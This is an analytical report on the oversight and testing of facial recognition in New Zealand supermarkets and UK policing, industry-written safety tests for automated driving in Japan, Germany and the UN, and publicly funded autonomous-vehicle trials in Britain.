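On 4 November 2026 the government responded to a public consultation on police use of facial recognition. It promised new legal safeguards and an independent watchdog, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reported that the rules would form part of a Police Reform Bill for England and Wales, with a separate code for businesses.

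William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who oversees police use of these technologies, supported the plan but asked for more detail on oversight. When the Cognitec results came out, he had urged the Home Office to consider how regulators would receive research on bias promptly. A regulator could do little about a biased system if the police and the Home Office could still withhold a test result for a year.

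## Facial recognition in New Zealand supermarkets: a retailer's trial under a regulator's eye

A trial in New Zealand tried to measure whether facial recognition reduces crime, whereas the British tests measured how well the software recognises faces. For seven months in 2024, cameras in 25 supermarkets compared every customer's face with a watchlist of people who had caused trouble there before. The company behind the stores, Foodstuffs North Island, wanted to use the technology and paid for the evaluation. But the Privacy Commissioner, who enforces New Zealand's privacy law, had recommended the trial and held a formal inquiry during it.

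### Who did what

Mary Sagen, a critic writing for the New Zealand Council for Civil Liberties, notes that Foodstuffs ran covert facial recognition trials in 2018 and that in 2021 it halted the technology in stores that later joined the 2024 trial. Her article, *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, cites the inquiry report by paragraph. Wright (2024), in *Fighting violence with facial recognition*, writes that the new trial came about because the Commissioner asked the company for evidence.

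Foodstuffs wrote the operating rules, defined the "harmful behaviour" it wanted to reduce and hired Scarlatti, an analytics firm, to evaluate the trial. Vix Vizion, an Australian company, supplied the software. Store staff compiled the watchlists, checked the alerts and recorded incidents in Auror, a platform for reporting retail crime.

It is less clear who designed the trial. Foodstuffs calls it "independently designed", and Consumer NZ's *Foodstuffs North Island’s facial recognition trial* credits the evaluator, Scarlatti, with designing and overseeing it. Scarlatti probably designed the measurements, and Foodstuffs probably decided how the stores would use the system.

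The Commissioner's inquiry began on 4 April 2024, almost four weeks after the last group of stores switched on their cameras. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Terms of reference*, the Commissioner could summon witnesses and obtain documents, and planned to audit watchlists and assess Scarlatti's findings. The Commissioner's staff visited 10 of the 25 stores. Sagen writes that Foodstuffs supervised their interviews with store employees, which may have made the employees less frank.

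Foodstuffs had also committed itself to a set of safeguards:

- The system deleted images that matched nobody on the watchlist, nearly all of them within a minute.
- Staff could not add anyone under 18, or anyone they thought vulnerable, to a watchlist.
- Stores did not share watchlists with each other.
- Two trained employees had to confirm a match before anyone approached the customer.
- Nobody could use the images to train the software.

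The company wrote these rules itself, in its privacy assessment before the trial. The Commissioner's role was to check whether stores followed them and whether they were enough.

### How Scarlatti estimated the effect

Scarlatti planned to compare the 25 trial stores with a similar number of stores without cameras, as Scoop's *Foodstuffs North Island’s Facial Recognition Trial Ends With Early Results Showing Success* describes. It did so because retail crime was rising across the whole company, which would have made a simple comparison of incidents before and after the cameras arrived misleading. The stores were not randomly assigned to the two groups.

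In a hypothetical example, serious incidents rise by 10% in the comparison stores but fall by 8% in the trial stores. The trial stores then have 0.92/1.10, or 84%, of the incidents they would have had if they had followed the comparison stores' trend, so the estimated effect is a 16% reduction.

Scarlatti estimated that the trial reduced harm by 16%, or about 100 assaults, cases of abuse and other serious incidents, according to Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial recognition trial reduces harm by 16%, justifies use* (2024). Scarlatti attributed about half of the reduction to staff approaching repeat offenders and the rest to offenders staying away. It called the evidence strong, but Foodstuffs' announcement gave no margin of error.

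A rough calculation shows why the margin matters. If 100 incidents were 16% of the total, the trial stores had about 525 incidents instead of 625. Suppose that the comparison stores had 625, that both groups had 625 in an equally long period beforehand, and that incidents were independent. With a 95% margin of error, the reduction could then be anywhere from about 1% to about 28%. A longer run of earlier data would narrow that range. Repeat offenders would widen it, because one person can cause several incidents.

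The comparison also weakened during the trial. Sagen, citing the inquiry report, says that the stores without cameras lost enthusiasm and supplied poorer data, so the method had to change. If those stores recorded fewer of their incidents, their crime would have seemed to fall, and Scarlatti would have underestimated the effect of the cameras. Other problems could have pushed the estimate up. If Foodstuffs put cameras in stores that had just had an unusually bad period, incidents there would probably have fallen anyway. Foodstuffs has also said that these stores tried extra security, better layouts and fog cannons, without giving dates, and any that began during the trial could have helped reduce incidents. The employees who recorded the incidents also knew that their store had the cameras, which could have influenced what they recorded.

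Even if the estimate is right for these 25 stores, it may be too high for others. The system can only recognise people who have offended before, and between 2023 and 2025 repeat offenders committed 58% of recorded incidents in the stores with facial recognition, compared with 47% across all the company's stores.

In September 2024 Foodstuffs announced that the trial had avoided an estimated 130 serious incidents, but in December it lowered the estimate to about 100. Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026) puts it at about 115. The evaluator's estimate for the whole period up to July 2026 is 369. These estimates work out at about 16 a month during the trial and 12 a month afterwards, if the number of stores stayed the same. The estimated reduction in serious harm is now 13%, so the effect seems to have lasted but may be fading.

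### Alerts and wrong approaches

| Event | Number |
|---|---|
| Faces scanned, counting repeat visits | 225,972,004 |
| Alerts | 1,742 |
| Alerts confirmed as matches | 1,208 |
| Customers approached after an alert | about 870 |
| Wrong person approached | at least 9 |
| Wrong person asked to leave | at least 2 |

Foodstuffs' general counsel said that with 1,742 alerts the company had "gotten it right over 98% of the time". That figure can only describe the software and the human checks combined, because staff confirmed just 69% of the alerts. As in the Metropolitan Police's street trials, the error rate depends on the denominator used.

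In the best-known mistake, staff wrongly removed a woman from a Rotorua supermarket in April 2024. The NZ Herald reported that the case went to the Human Rights Review Tribunal. Foodstuffs raised the match threshold from 90% to 92.5% during the trial, after false matches harmed two people, according to MinterEllisonRuddWatts' *Privacy Commissioner releases findings on facial recognition technology trial* (2025). These percentages are similarity scores, so a match at 90% does not have a 90% chance of being correct.

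Scarlatti blamed all nine wrong approaches on failures in the human process, but the equipment also made the checks harder. The handheld devices showed staff an extreme close-up of the face, without hair or clothing, according to interest.co.nz's *Facial recognition technology trial reduced violence in supermarkets*. Some watchlist photographs were also poor. The Commissioner found that Foodstuffs should have checked for low-quality images before the trial began, and that its failure to do so was one of four causes of a serious misidentification.

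The true number of mistakes is unknown. Sagen quotes the inquiry report as finding up to 13 cases in which the checks failed, and another 104 in which the store's notes did not make clear whether the person was a match, whether staff had approached them, or both. She adds these to get 117 potential failures. Many of the 104 may have been correct matches with careless notes, so 117 is an upper limit. But without knowing what happened in those 104 cases, the company cannot say that it made only nine mistakes.

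Scarlatti thought that facial recognition most likely makes false approaches more common, because staff approach more people, but judged that the benefits outweighed this risk. In support, its director cited a survey of over 1,000 adults in which 79% accepted the technology in shops even if it reduced harm by less than 1%. The survey shows only that people tolerate the cameras, and the Commissioner noted that most people would rather have more security staff.

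### What the Commissioner concluded

On 4 June 2025 the Commissioner, Michael Webster, announced that the trial had complied with the Privacy Act. He found that capturing every visitor's face was highly intrusive, but that the safeguards had reduced the intrusion to an acceptable level. He also accepted that the cameras had made "a clear difference", especially to violence. Part of the evidence was that 12 of 85 incidents in the first half of the trial involved physical violence, compared with 1 of 48 in the second half. That drop is probably too large to be chance, but the cameras ran in both halves, so it is weak evidence of their effect.

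The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *FRT Inquiry* (2025), a summary of the findings, recommends treating the results with "a degree of caution" because of possible bias. Overseas developers had built the software without training data for New Zealand's population, so the Commissioner could not be confident that it worked equally well for Māori and Pacific people. Foodstuffs points out that NIST, the American public laboratory, has tested the software and found it highly accurate on unposed photographs. That is useful evidence about the algorithm, but it does not show how often the system misidentifies Māori customers in a New Zealand shop.

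According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Inquiry into Foodstuffs North Island trial use of facial recognition technology*, the legal conclusion applied only to the way the system operated during the trial, and Foodstuffs had to make further improvements, including larger images on the handheld devices, before using the system permanently or in more stores. Warner, in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, a column for privacy professionals, reported that the finding was "not a green light" for other retailers. The justice minister, Paul Goldsmith, was less cautious and welcomed the report as showing that the technology is "an effective way of combating retail crime".

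Sagen's strongest objection concerns necessity. Under the law, a company should not collect such sensitive information if a less intrusive method would work. The trial compared stores with cameras to stores without them, but never to stores that spent the same money on more guards, so its data cannot show that facial recognition works better than guards. Sagen concludes that continued use is unlawful, which goes too far, since a regulator can judge the alternatives from other evidence. Foodstuffs says it had already tried other measures and that none of them identified repeat offenders before they acted again.

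### The biometric code and the retailers that followed

The Commissioner was working on general rules for biometrics before the trial. Digital Policy Alert's *Privacy Commissioner Biometric Processing Privacy Code* dates the first step to November 2023. The Commissioner issued the code, which has the force of law, on 21 July 2025, seven weeks after publishing the inquiry's findings. Warner names those findings as an influence on the code. The code took effect on 3 November 2025 for new systems, while organisations already using biometrics had until 3 August 2026 to comply.

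A retailer must now show that facial recognition is necessary and proportionate and that it has considered less intrusive options. The Commissioner does not expect every retailer to repeat Foodstuffs' trial. This spares shoppers near-identical trials but lets companies rely on a result from 25 stores that followed the same rules.

Foodstuffs South Island, a separate company, began a three-month trial in three Christchurch supermarkets in October 2025 and cited the North Island trial as evidence of effectiveness, according to Biometric Update's *Foodstuffs releases privacy assessment for FRT trial in NZ grocery stores*. The company also said that teenagers were its worst repeat offenders. Its system excludes teenagers, so the North Island's estimate may be a poor guide to what the system can achieve.

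By June 2026 the hardware chain Bunnings was using facial recognition in 32 North Island stores, according to Local Matters' *Facial recognition rollout reaches Mangawhai* (2026). The homeware and sports goods retailer Briscoe Group was running a trial. In December Woolworths, the other big supermarket group, confirmed it was testing the technology in two Auckland stores. News Wire's *Woolworths trials facial recognition in Auckland supermarkets* (2026) reported that it had waited to see how other retailers' trials went, then tried four suppliers' systems in a support office.

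Foodstuffs North Island has kept its system and raised the threshold to 93%, above the Commissioner's minimum of 92.5% but below the 94% suggested as a possible setting for permanent use. The company's current rules allow staff to put someone on a watchlist for stealing high-value items, as well as for violence or threats.

Official advice has lagged behind these rollouts. In September 2026 the Commissioner was still developing detailed guidance for retailers on facial recognition and had no release date for it, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *How retailers can protect personal information* (2026). The government's safeguards were also unfinished in December.

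### What legal powers added

Australia's advisory board saw only what the project director chose to show it. In New Zealand, Foodstuffs knew that the Commissioner could demand documents it would rather withhold and take action over any breach of the law. The Commissioner's staff also went into stores to see how employees used the system. The inquiry's findings on the unclear records, the poor photographs and the handheld devices are much more specific than anything in Foodstuffs' announcement of Scarlatti's results.

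The Commissioner also controlled the final report. Foodstuffs received a draft and could comment on it, but the Commissioner could publish without its agreement, unlike in Australia, where providers had to agree before publication.

However, the Commissioner's office had recommended the trial, so it had some interest in the trial being worthwhile. It also relied on Scarlatti for the main estimate of the effect, and a privacy regulator is better equipped to judge whether a store handles data lawfully than whether a 16% reduction is real.

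Legal powers also cannot recover information that nobody collected. The terms of reference included the effect on Māori, Pasifika, Indian and Asian shoppers, but the stores had not recorded the ethnicity of the people they misidentified. Asking wrongly accused customers for their ethnicity would have been awkward, and nine cases were too few to prove much. A separate test with volunteers, like NPL's in Britain, could have measured the software's errors by ethnic group before the cameras scanned any customers. The Commissioner could have recommended such a test along with the trial.

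## Automated driving in Japan and Germany: carmakers write the safety test

Japanese carmakers wrote much of a test for automated vehicles that governments later put into international law. They built on a testing method that German carmakers had helped develop with public money. The test is for systems that do all the driving for at least part of a journey, when the person behind the wheel may not be watching the road.

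### Why test mileage is not enough

The obvious test is to drive the vehicles until they have proved safe, but fatal crashes are too rare for that. Suppose human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles, which is close to the American rate, and a company wants 95% confidence that its system is no worse. If a system causes r deaths per mile, its chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − r)ⁿ. The company must drive so far that a system as dangerous as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

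(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3/r

Showing with 95% confidence that automated cars have a death rate below one per 100 million miles would take about 300 million miles of driving without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need almost 14 years to cover that distance. If one person died, the requirement would rise to about 474 million miles.

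Showing that a system is safer than human drivers takes much more driving. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework* (2026) cites an estimate of 11 billion miles. At the same assumed death rate, a company whose system is a fifth safer would need a similar distance, about 12 billion miles, to have an 80% chance of showing that it is. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and the safer system about 99. Over a much shorter distance, luck could easily explain the difference.

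The association, known as JAMA, has other objections to relying on mileage. A company that changes its software has to start the test driving again. Companies generally keep the results confidential, and a regulator would struggle to reanalyse so much data. Even a very long drive may miss the combination of light, road and traffic that later causes a crash.

These are good reasons not to rely on mileage alone, but common events require far fewer test miles. If a type of minor crash happens once in a million miles, three million miles without one are enough. Trials on public roads can also reveal problems that nobody thought to test for.

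### PEGASUS and VVM

Germany's main response was PEGASUS, a research project that ran from 2016 to 2019. The federal economics ministry paid part of the cost. The partners included Volkswagen, BMW and Daimler, along with parts suppliers, research institutes and the certification firm TÜV SÜD. A successor project, VVM (verification and validation methods), had a similar mix of partners and public money. It ran until 2023 and moved from motorways to city traffic.

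The PEGASUS partners developed a way of testing by scenario. Testers recreate a dangerous situation in a simulator or on a track instead of waiting for it to occur on the road. They describe the situation at three levels of detail. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "another car cuts in". A logical scenario adds a range for each quantity, such as a gap of 0 to 60 metres. A concrete scenario has one value from each range, so testers can run it.

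PEGASUS built its catalogue of scenarios largely from recorded traffic and crash data. JAMA acknowledges the advantage that regulators and companies can share public data, but objects that the catalogue can contain only what somebody has recorded. Recordings of vehicles' paths also rarely show why a sensor failed to detect something.

*The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) illustrates the first problem. It contains 136 cut-ins and 38 cases of a car braking ahead, selected for their relevance to the UN rules on automated lane keeping. They come from highD, a collection of drone recordings of German motorways. The hardest braking was 3.3 metres per second squared (m/s²), while the UN rules specify a test at 6 m/s². Ordinary traffic contains few emergencies, so a test drawn only from recordings would be too easy.

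### SAKURA and the JAMA framework

Japan's economy ministry has funded a counterpart to PEGASUS, called SAKURA, since 2018. *Towards the Harmonization of Safety Assessment Methods of Automated Driving*, a joint paper by SAKURA and two related programmes, SIP-adus and HEADSTART, explains that SAKURA adapted the three levels of scenario from PEGASUS. It credits JAMA, the trade association of the companies whose cars would face the test, with "technical and strategic leadership" on passenger cars.

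JAMA published the first version of its framework in October 2020. Version 4.0, from March 2026, adds scenarios with pedestrians and more on cyclists. All 12 members of the committee behind it work for vehicle manufacturers. The chief is from Toyota, and the deputies are from Honda and Nissan. Six advisers come from the Japan Automobile Research Institute. None of the members or advisers listed is from a regulator, an insurer or a road safety group.

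To avoid depending on recordings, JAMA starts from the three things a driver does: perceive, decide and operate the vehicle. Each has its own dangers, such as glare that hides a car from the cameras, another driver doing something dangerous, or a gust of wind that pushes the vehicle sideways. For dangers from other traffic, JAMA combines the road layout, the automated vehicle's manoeuvre and the other vehicle's behaviour into 58 scenarios, which it checked against German, American and Japanese crash data.

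The list is a more systematic starting point than a collection of recordings. However, it mainly covers encounters between two vehicles, and JAMA handles more complicated traffic by breaking it into a sequence of events.

JAMA takes its pass mark from a principle that the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted in 2019. The principle is that an automated vehicle must not cause injury or death in an accident that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". Engineers need a numerical definition of that phrase before they can test against it.

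### A cut-in, step by step

Suppose an automated car is travelling at 60 km/h when a slower car moves into its lane from the next one.

Researchers first need to know which cut-ins are foreseeable. They record traffic with instrumented cars and fixed cameras, and for each cut-in they note both cars' speeds, the gap between them and the other car's sideways speed. The gap and the speed difference tend to vary together, so the researchers estimate the probability of each combination of the two. Sideways speed is nearly independent of both, so they estimate its probability separately and multiply the two probabilities.

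Any combination that occurs more often than a chosen threshold counts as reasonably foreseeable. JAMA says the threshold should reflect factors such as social acceptability, but gives no number in its account of the cut-in. Data on how often an event occurs can't determine how rare it must be before a company may ignore it, just as data can't determine the acceptable error rate for age checks.

JAMA uses a mathematical model of a "competent and careful" human driver to decide which foreseeable crashes are preventable. The table gives the model's values and the evidence for them.

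| Part of the driver's response | Value | JAMA's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways drift the driver ignores | 0.375 m either side of the lane's centre | Median drift in recorded traffic |
| Time to judge the danger | 0.4 seconds | 20 ordinary drivers in a simulator |
| Delay before the brakes act | 0.75 seconds | Japanese police and court practice |
| Hardest braking | 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²) | 183 drivers with safety training |
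| Time to reach hardest braking | 0.6 seconds | Braking by trained drivers |
| Braking starts only if a collision is this close | 2 seconds | UN guidelines on collision warnings |

Suppose the other car is doing 30 km/h and moves sideways at 1.8 metres per second, the maximum JAMA uses for cut-ins. The gap closes at 8.3 metres per second. A simplified calculation shows how much of it the reference driver uses up:

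- 1.7 metres while the other car drifts 0.375 metres, which takes 0.21 seconds
- 3.3 metres while judging the danger
- 6.3 metres before the brakes act
- 7.0 metres while braking to the other car's speed

The total is about 18 metres. If the gap at the start is 20 metres, the reference driver avoids the crash, so an automated car that crashes fails the test. If the gap is 15 metres, the reference driver crashes, so the automated car may crash too, but it must keep trying to avoid the collision.

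Testers repeat this for many combinations of speeds. Under JAMA's procedure for the UN rules, they simulate gaps at the reference driver's limit and 1, 2, 10 and 30 metres longer. They also simulate a gap 5 metres shorter than the limit, to check that the system still responds.

The values in the table determine how hard the test is. Drivers in the simulator took 0.8 seconds to judge the danger the first time, and took 0.4 seconds only after they had come to expect a cut-in. If the table used 0.8 seconds, the limit in the example would rise to about 22 metres, and a system that crashed at 20 metres would pass.

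JAMA chose the stricter figure here. It also assumed harder braking than the 0.689 g that ordinary drivers managed, and a shorter delay than the one second used in a World Health Organization manual. These choices are evidence against the suspicion that the industry simply picked an easy benchmark.

### How the method became an international rule

SAKURA took the method to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The project says it worked with other countries to propose ISO 34502, a standard for evaluating automated driving by scenario. The joint paper lists SAKURA as leading the standard's development. ISO published the standard in 2022.

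An ISO standard is voluntary unless a law requires it, but UN Regulation 157 is binding in the countries that apply it. Governments adopted it in 2020 for automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car on a motorway and were at first limited to 60 km/h. The table below shows who proposed what on testing. It is compiled mostly from GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 157*, an index of negotiating documents.

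| Date | Source | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | The EU's Joint Research Centre | Comments on the proposed traffic scenarios |
| January 2020 | France and Germany | Draft test requirements and a list of tests |
| January 2020 | Japan | Performance thresholds for the cut-in test |
| January 2020 | OICA and CLEPA | Draft text for the annex on test procedures |
| February 2020 | Germany | Reasons for the cut-in requirements |
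| February 2020 | OICA | Criteria for avoiding a collision in a cut-in |
| February 2020 | Japan | Presentation of the appendix on critical scenarios |

OICA is the international association of carmakers, and CLEPA represents European parts suppliers. Both could therefore propose wording directly, alongside governments. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for ALKS traffic disturbance scenario* (2021) also names Japan as the source of the proposal.

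In situations without a more specific rule, the regulation requires a system to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, and refers to the appendix for guidance. The text on Lexploria, a legal database, includes a specific rule for cut-ins. One condition of that rule is that the other car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

The regulation now contains two reference drivers, JAMA's and the fuzzy safety model. Researchers at the EU's Joint Research Centre developed the fuzzy safety model because they thought a careful driver would anticipate danger and slow down gently before an emergency. By getting it added, they showed that a public body with its own engineers could challenge the industry's proposal.

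### Testing the reference driver

Four years after governments adopted the regulation, *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) tested whether these model drivers are competent and careful. The researchers reconstructed 38 near-crashes from an American study that had filmed volunteers' everyday driving. In each one, a car had cut in front of the volunteer, who braked in time. The researchers then replaced the volunteer's braking with each model's response.

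| | JAMA's model | Fuzzy safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Events in which the model braked | 34 | 38 |
| Braked later than the human | 27 | 10 |
| Median difference from the human | 0.5 seconds later | 0.7 seconds earlier |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

Without braking, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash, and JAMA's model failed to prevent three of those. In all three, the other car moved sideways quickly. The model waits for the car to drift a fixed distance and then takes a fixed time to react, whereas a person who sees a car swerving reacts sooner.

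The sample excluded crashes, which biases the comparison slightly against the model because every human driver in the sample avoided one. But only three of the 685 events the researchers sampled from were crashes, and excluding them does not explain why the model usually braked later. Two-thirds of the human drivers were under 35, so they were probably not exceptionally skilled. JAMA chose strict individual values for the model, but it still did not perform as well as these drivers.

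The fuzzy safety model has the opposite fault of sometimes braking for harmless drifting, once by a car two lanes away. It could therefore label a crash preventable when no real driver would have prevented it, which would make the test stricter than regulators intended.

Olleja and colleagues found only one earlier study that had assessed the two models. The second model's developers ran it, using everyday traffic without near-crashes. Governments had therefore written JAMA's driver model into law before anyone had published a test of it in the situations it was meant for.

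Other researchers question the use of a single fixed driver. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) proposes giving each scenario a probability that a skilled driver would crash, instead of a yes or no. Simplifying the traffic can also change how a model driver performs, according to *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024), which compares recorded events with versions reduced to a few numbers.

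### The UN rules of 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN forum adopted its first global rules for fully automated driving. They consist of UN Regulation 185, for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and a parallel global technical regulation that also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported support from Canada, China, the EU, Japan, Britain and the United States. It said the rules were expected to enter into force within about a month, while The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027.

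The new rules keep the "competent and careful driver" standard but depend much less on fixed tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, explained that the rules rely more on requiring each manufacturer to have an audited safety management system, make a "safety case" (a reasoned argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe), and monitor and report on its vehicles in use.

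Manufacturers would also have more say over the comparison with a human driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes proposed guidance under which each manufacturer should explain how it determines and applies this comparison. The manufacturer could use a reference driver, rules of good behaviour or both, and "no single approach is presumed better". Britain made a similar proposal in May 2026.

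This flexibility makes sense for vehicles that drive in cities, where nobody could write a pass mark for every situation. It would also let a company avoid a model as flawed as JAMA's. But outsiders can examine the reference drivers in Regulation 157, while a company's own model may appear only in a safety case that the public never sees. An approval authority would need enough expertise to recognise a weak model. Monitoring after sale is a useful backstop, but it detects mistakes only once the vehicles are on the road.

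### How much the conflict of interest matters

Whoever writes a driving test influences its result through what the test omits as well as through the pass mark, as companies do when they write AI benchmarks. JAMA leaves out the stage before a danger becomes acute. It gives the example of a vehicle ahead with a load that looks likely to fall. A careful driver would drop back, but JAMA considers such anticipation part of "competitive development" between companies and therefore unsuitable for a uniform test. A fair test of anticipation is hard to write, but the exclusion also spares manufacturers a requirement that the EU's researchers thought important enough to build into their own model.

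JAMA's simulations for Regulation 157 are also narrow. The road is straight, level and dry, with a friction coefficient of 1.0, the top of the range JAMA gives for dry roads. The framework covers rain, glare and crosswinds elsewhere, but these simulations do not test how a system copes with them. The manufacturer runs the simulations itself. It must first check its simulator against a real car, and the real car has to stop with more room to spare than the simulated one. However, the manufacturer chooses the scenarios for that check.

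The arrangement can be defended on the grounds that the method is public, states negotiated it and anyone can challenge it. Much of this is true. JAMA publishes its reasoning in a document of more than 300 pages, far more than most industries disclose about their tests. Olleja and colleagues could use open-source versions of both model drivers. Governments also disagreed. When Germany proposed raising the speed limit for lane keeping systems to 130 km/h, Switzerland objected that its ongoing review of traffic rules assumed a limit of 60 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The forum later accepted the higher limit.

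The Japanese government had funded the research that the carmakers' association led, so negotiation between states was a weaker check on Japan's proposals than it might seem. Openness to challenge has not yet led to a correction either. Version 4.0 of the framework, published almost two years after the near-crash study, still gives the same values for the reference driver in a cut-in.

The most important data are still private. JAMA publishes charts and summary figures from its traffic recordings and driver experiments, but not enough for an outsider to recalculate the values. It acknowledges that companies generally keep the results of long road tests confidential. In JAMA's procedure for approval under Regulation 157, the manufacturer gives the authority its simulation results and details of the simulator, but there is no step for publishing them. So although researchers can show that the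 reference driver brakes too late, they cannot find out by how much a particular car outperformed it.

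## Road trials by groups of companies in Britain and China

Britain and China have both let groups of companies try out automated vehicles in public, but for different purposes. The British trials, which began in 2015, were research projects meant to help the government prepare for driverless vehicles in general. China's pilot, announced in 2023, is a way for companies to get permission for a particular vehicle to drive itself on particular roads, so a company has more to lose there if its vehicle fails.

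### Three publicly funded British consortia

In 2014 Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, selected three projects in a competition open only to consortia based in a town or city. The table takes planned costs from Innovate UK's *Results of competition* (2014) and consortium members from TRL's *GATEway Project* (2018), TransportXtra and other sources.

| | GATEway | UK Autodrive | VENTURER |
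|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | TRL, a transport research company | Arup, an engineering firm | Atkins, an engineering firm |
| Place | Greenwich | Milton Keynes and Coventry | Bristol and South Gloucestershire |
| Some other members | Greenwich council, the insurer RSA, Westfield, Fusion Processing, University of Greenwich | Jaguar Land Rover, Ford, Tata, the insurer AXA, both city councils, University of Oxford | AXA, the law firm Burges Salmon |
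| Planned cost | £7.9 million | £17.6 million | £5.1 million |
| Planned public grant | £5.5 million | £9.2 million | £3.3 million |

The competition offered £10 million, but the grants came to almost £18 million. *UK Connected & Autonomous Vehicle Research & Development Projects 2018* (2018), a booklet from the government's Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles (CCAV), reprints the competition's terms, which called for consortia capable of "proving how driverless vehicles will be integrated in a real-world environment". This wording presupposes that the vehicles will be integrated.

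VENTURER used a simulator and controlled roads to study how a car hands control back to its driver and how it handles other traffic. South Gloucestershire Council's *Transport Minister and Business Secretary launch VENTURER driverless car trial* (2015) lists legal and insurance questions among the project's aims. AXA and Burges Salmon, which both had a commercial interest in the answers, published its final report. Wheels Within Wales' *What to expect in three years and 30 years* called the report a blueprint for driverless cars on British roads by 2021, and said some of the project's suggestions had become part of the framework for a bill then before Parliament.

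UK Autodrive demonstrated cars on test tracks, then on selected roads in its two cities, where it also tested small driverless pods. The project studied public attitudes, cybersecurity and insurance as well. Gowling WLG, its member law firm, used its announcement of the final report, *UK Autodrive launches final project report*, to promote a forthcoming paper on why British policy needed to change. In both projects, companies that helped produce the evidence also campaigned on the law.

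### What GATEway measured

GATEway ran trials of automated parking, grocery deliveries and a passenger shuttle. In the shuttle trial in March 2018, four pods carried about 320 people along a 3.4 km route on the Greenwich Peninsula. A trained steward sat in each pod, ready to take over, and at least ten staff were on duty each day.

The main published result is a survey in *Trial 1* (Fernández-Medina, Delmonte and colleagues, 2018), in which 86% of the 118 passengers who answered said they had felt safe. About a quarter had a professional interest in driverless vehicles, so they were hardly typical of the public. While 94% expected to feel safe in a pod with an attendant during the day, only 58% expected to without one. TRL's closing summary, *This is Just the Beginning*, gives a higher figure of 92% for the share who had felt safe.

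There is less evidence on how well the pods drove. TRL's *Safety and Insurance* lists four incidents across the project's trials, none of which caused an injury. Two involved pedestrians, a third involved a distracted steward, and in the fourth the control system misjudged a bend. Passengers described other problems. One wrote that the steward had taken control several times to avoid stationary objects, and another wrote that two pods had met head-on and neither gave way.

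These accounts don't contradict TRL's list, because a steward can take over before anything counts as an incident. But a regulator would most want to know the number of takeovers, since it indicates how the pods would have performed without a steward. The 19 reports on TRL's publication list include neither the full safety case nor the vehicles' logs.

The pods covered only 2,299 miles, including testing. No injuries occurred, but by the same calculation that applies to carmakers' test mileage, this shows with 95% confidence only that injuries happen less than once every 770 miles or so when a steward is on board.

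GATEway was mainly about public attitudes, so its low mileage is not a fault in itself. But TRL still concluded that such services were "a viable public transport solution of the future" and declared that the project had met every objective, including one to put Britain at the forefront of the market and attract investment. A consortium with that objective has a reason to present its trial as a success.

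### Who reviews a trial's safety case

A British trial with a safety driver or remote operator needs no permit. Under the Department for Transport's *Code of Practice* (2023), the legal requirements are someone ready to take control, a roadworthy vehicle and insurance. The department also expects the organiser to write a safety case covering the vehicles, where they will run, how safety drivers are trained, who is responsible for what, and the evidence that the trial can run safely.

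TRL began its risk assessment for GATEway with a workshop where experts and consortium members listed what could go wrong. It checked the list against published research, then rated each risk on its own four-colour scale. Black meant that the trial could not proceed, and red meant that the activity had to stop while staff reviewed the precautions. The precautions included tests of the sensors and brakes, and a "creep mode" that slowed a pod to about 2 mph. TRL revised the assessment as incidents occurred.

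The organiser then has to satisfy the local authority, landowners and insurers, as TRL's *Trialling organisation guidance* explains. In GATEway, two of these reviewers, Greenwich council and RSA, were members of the consortium. RSA still had good reason to be strict, because it would have had to pay claims. The council was responsible for its residents' safety, but it was also promoting the borough as a centre for this kind of technology.

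TRL's influence extended beyond its own trials. TRL's Camilla Fowler was the technical author of a government-funded national standard for trial safety cases (Fowler, 2020, *PAS 1881:2020*). TRL was also one of three organisations that wrote Zenzic's *Safety Case Framework* (2021), a guide for safety case reviewers. TRL was an understandable choice because few organisations had comparable experience. But if TRL overlooked a type of risk, reviewers following its advice might overlook it too.

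The standard also leaves out the safety of the vehicle's own systems and relies on separate assessments of them, according to BSI's *Assuring the safety of automated vehicle trials and testing*. A council officer given a fully compliant safety case must still trust whoever assessed the software. In a later London trial, the developer, StreetDrone, itself signed off the safety drivers' competence, according to TRL's *SMLL Abridged Safety Case for automated public road trials London*.

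### From the trials to the 2024 Act

The trials' clearest influence was on the code of practice. GATEway started from the 2015 version, and the Department for Transport wrote that lessons from British trials had made the later revision necessary. The revised code covers safety cases and public engagement more fully. It also recommends that organisers publish a shortened safety case, an idea it credits to research by the Transport Systems Catapult, a member of UK Autodrive. Publication is still voluntary. The latest revision, in June 2026, simplified the requirements for safety drivers, according to the change log of the department's *Trialling automated vehicle technologies in public* (2019).

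The link to the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is less direct. The Act grew out of a four-year review by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission. Their final report, published in January 2022, covered the authorisation of vehicles, safety in use and a duty of candour. According to a later UK government policy paper, they also recommended an independent unit to investigate serious collisions. The consortium trials had explored some of the same legal problems, but they included too little driving to show how safe the vehicles would be.

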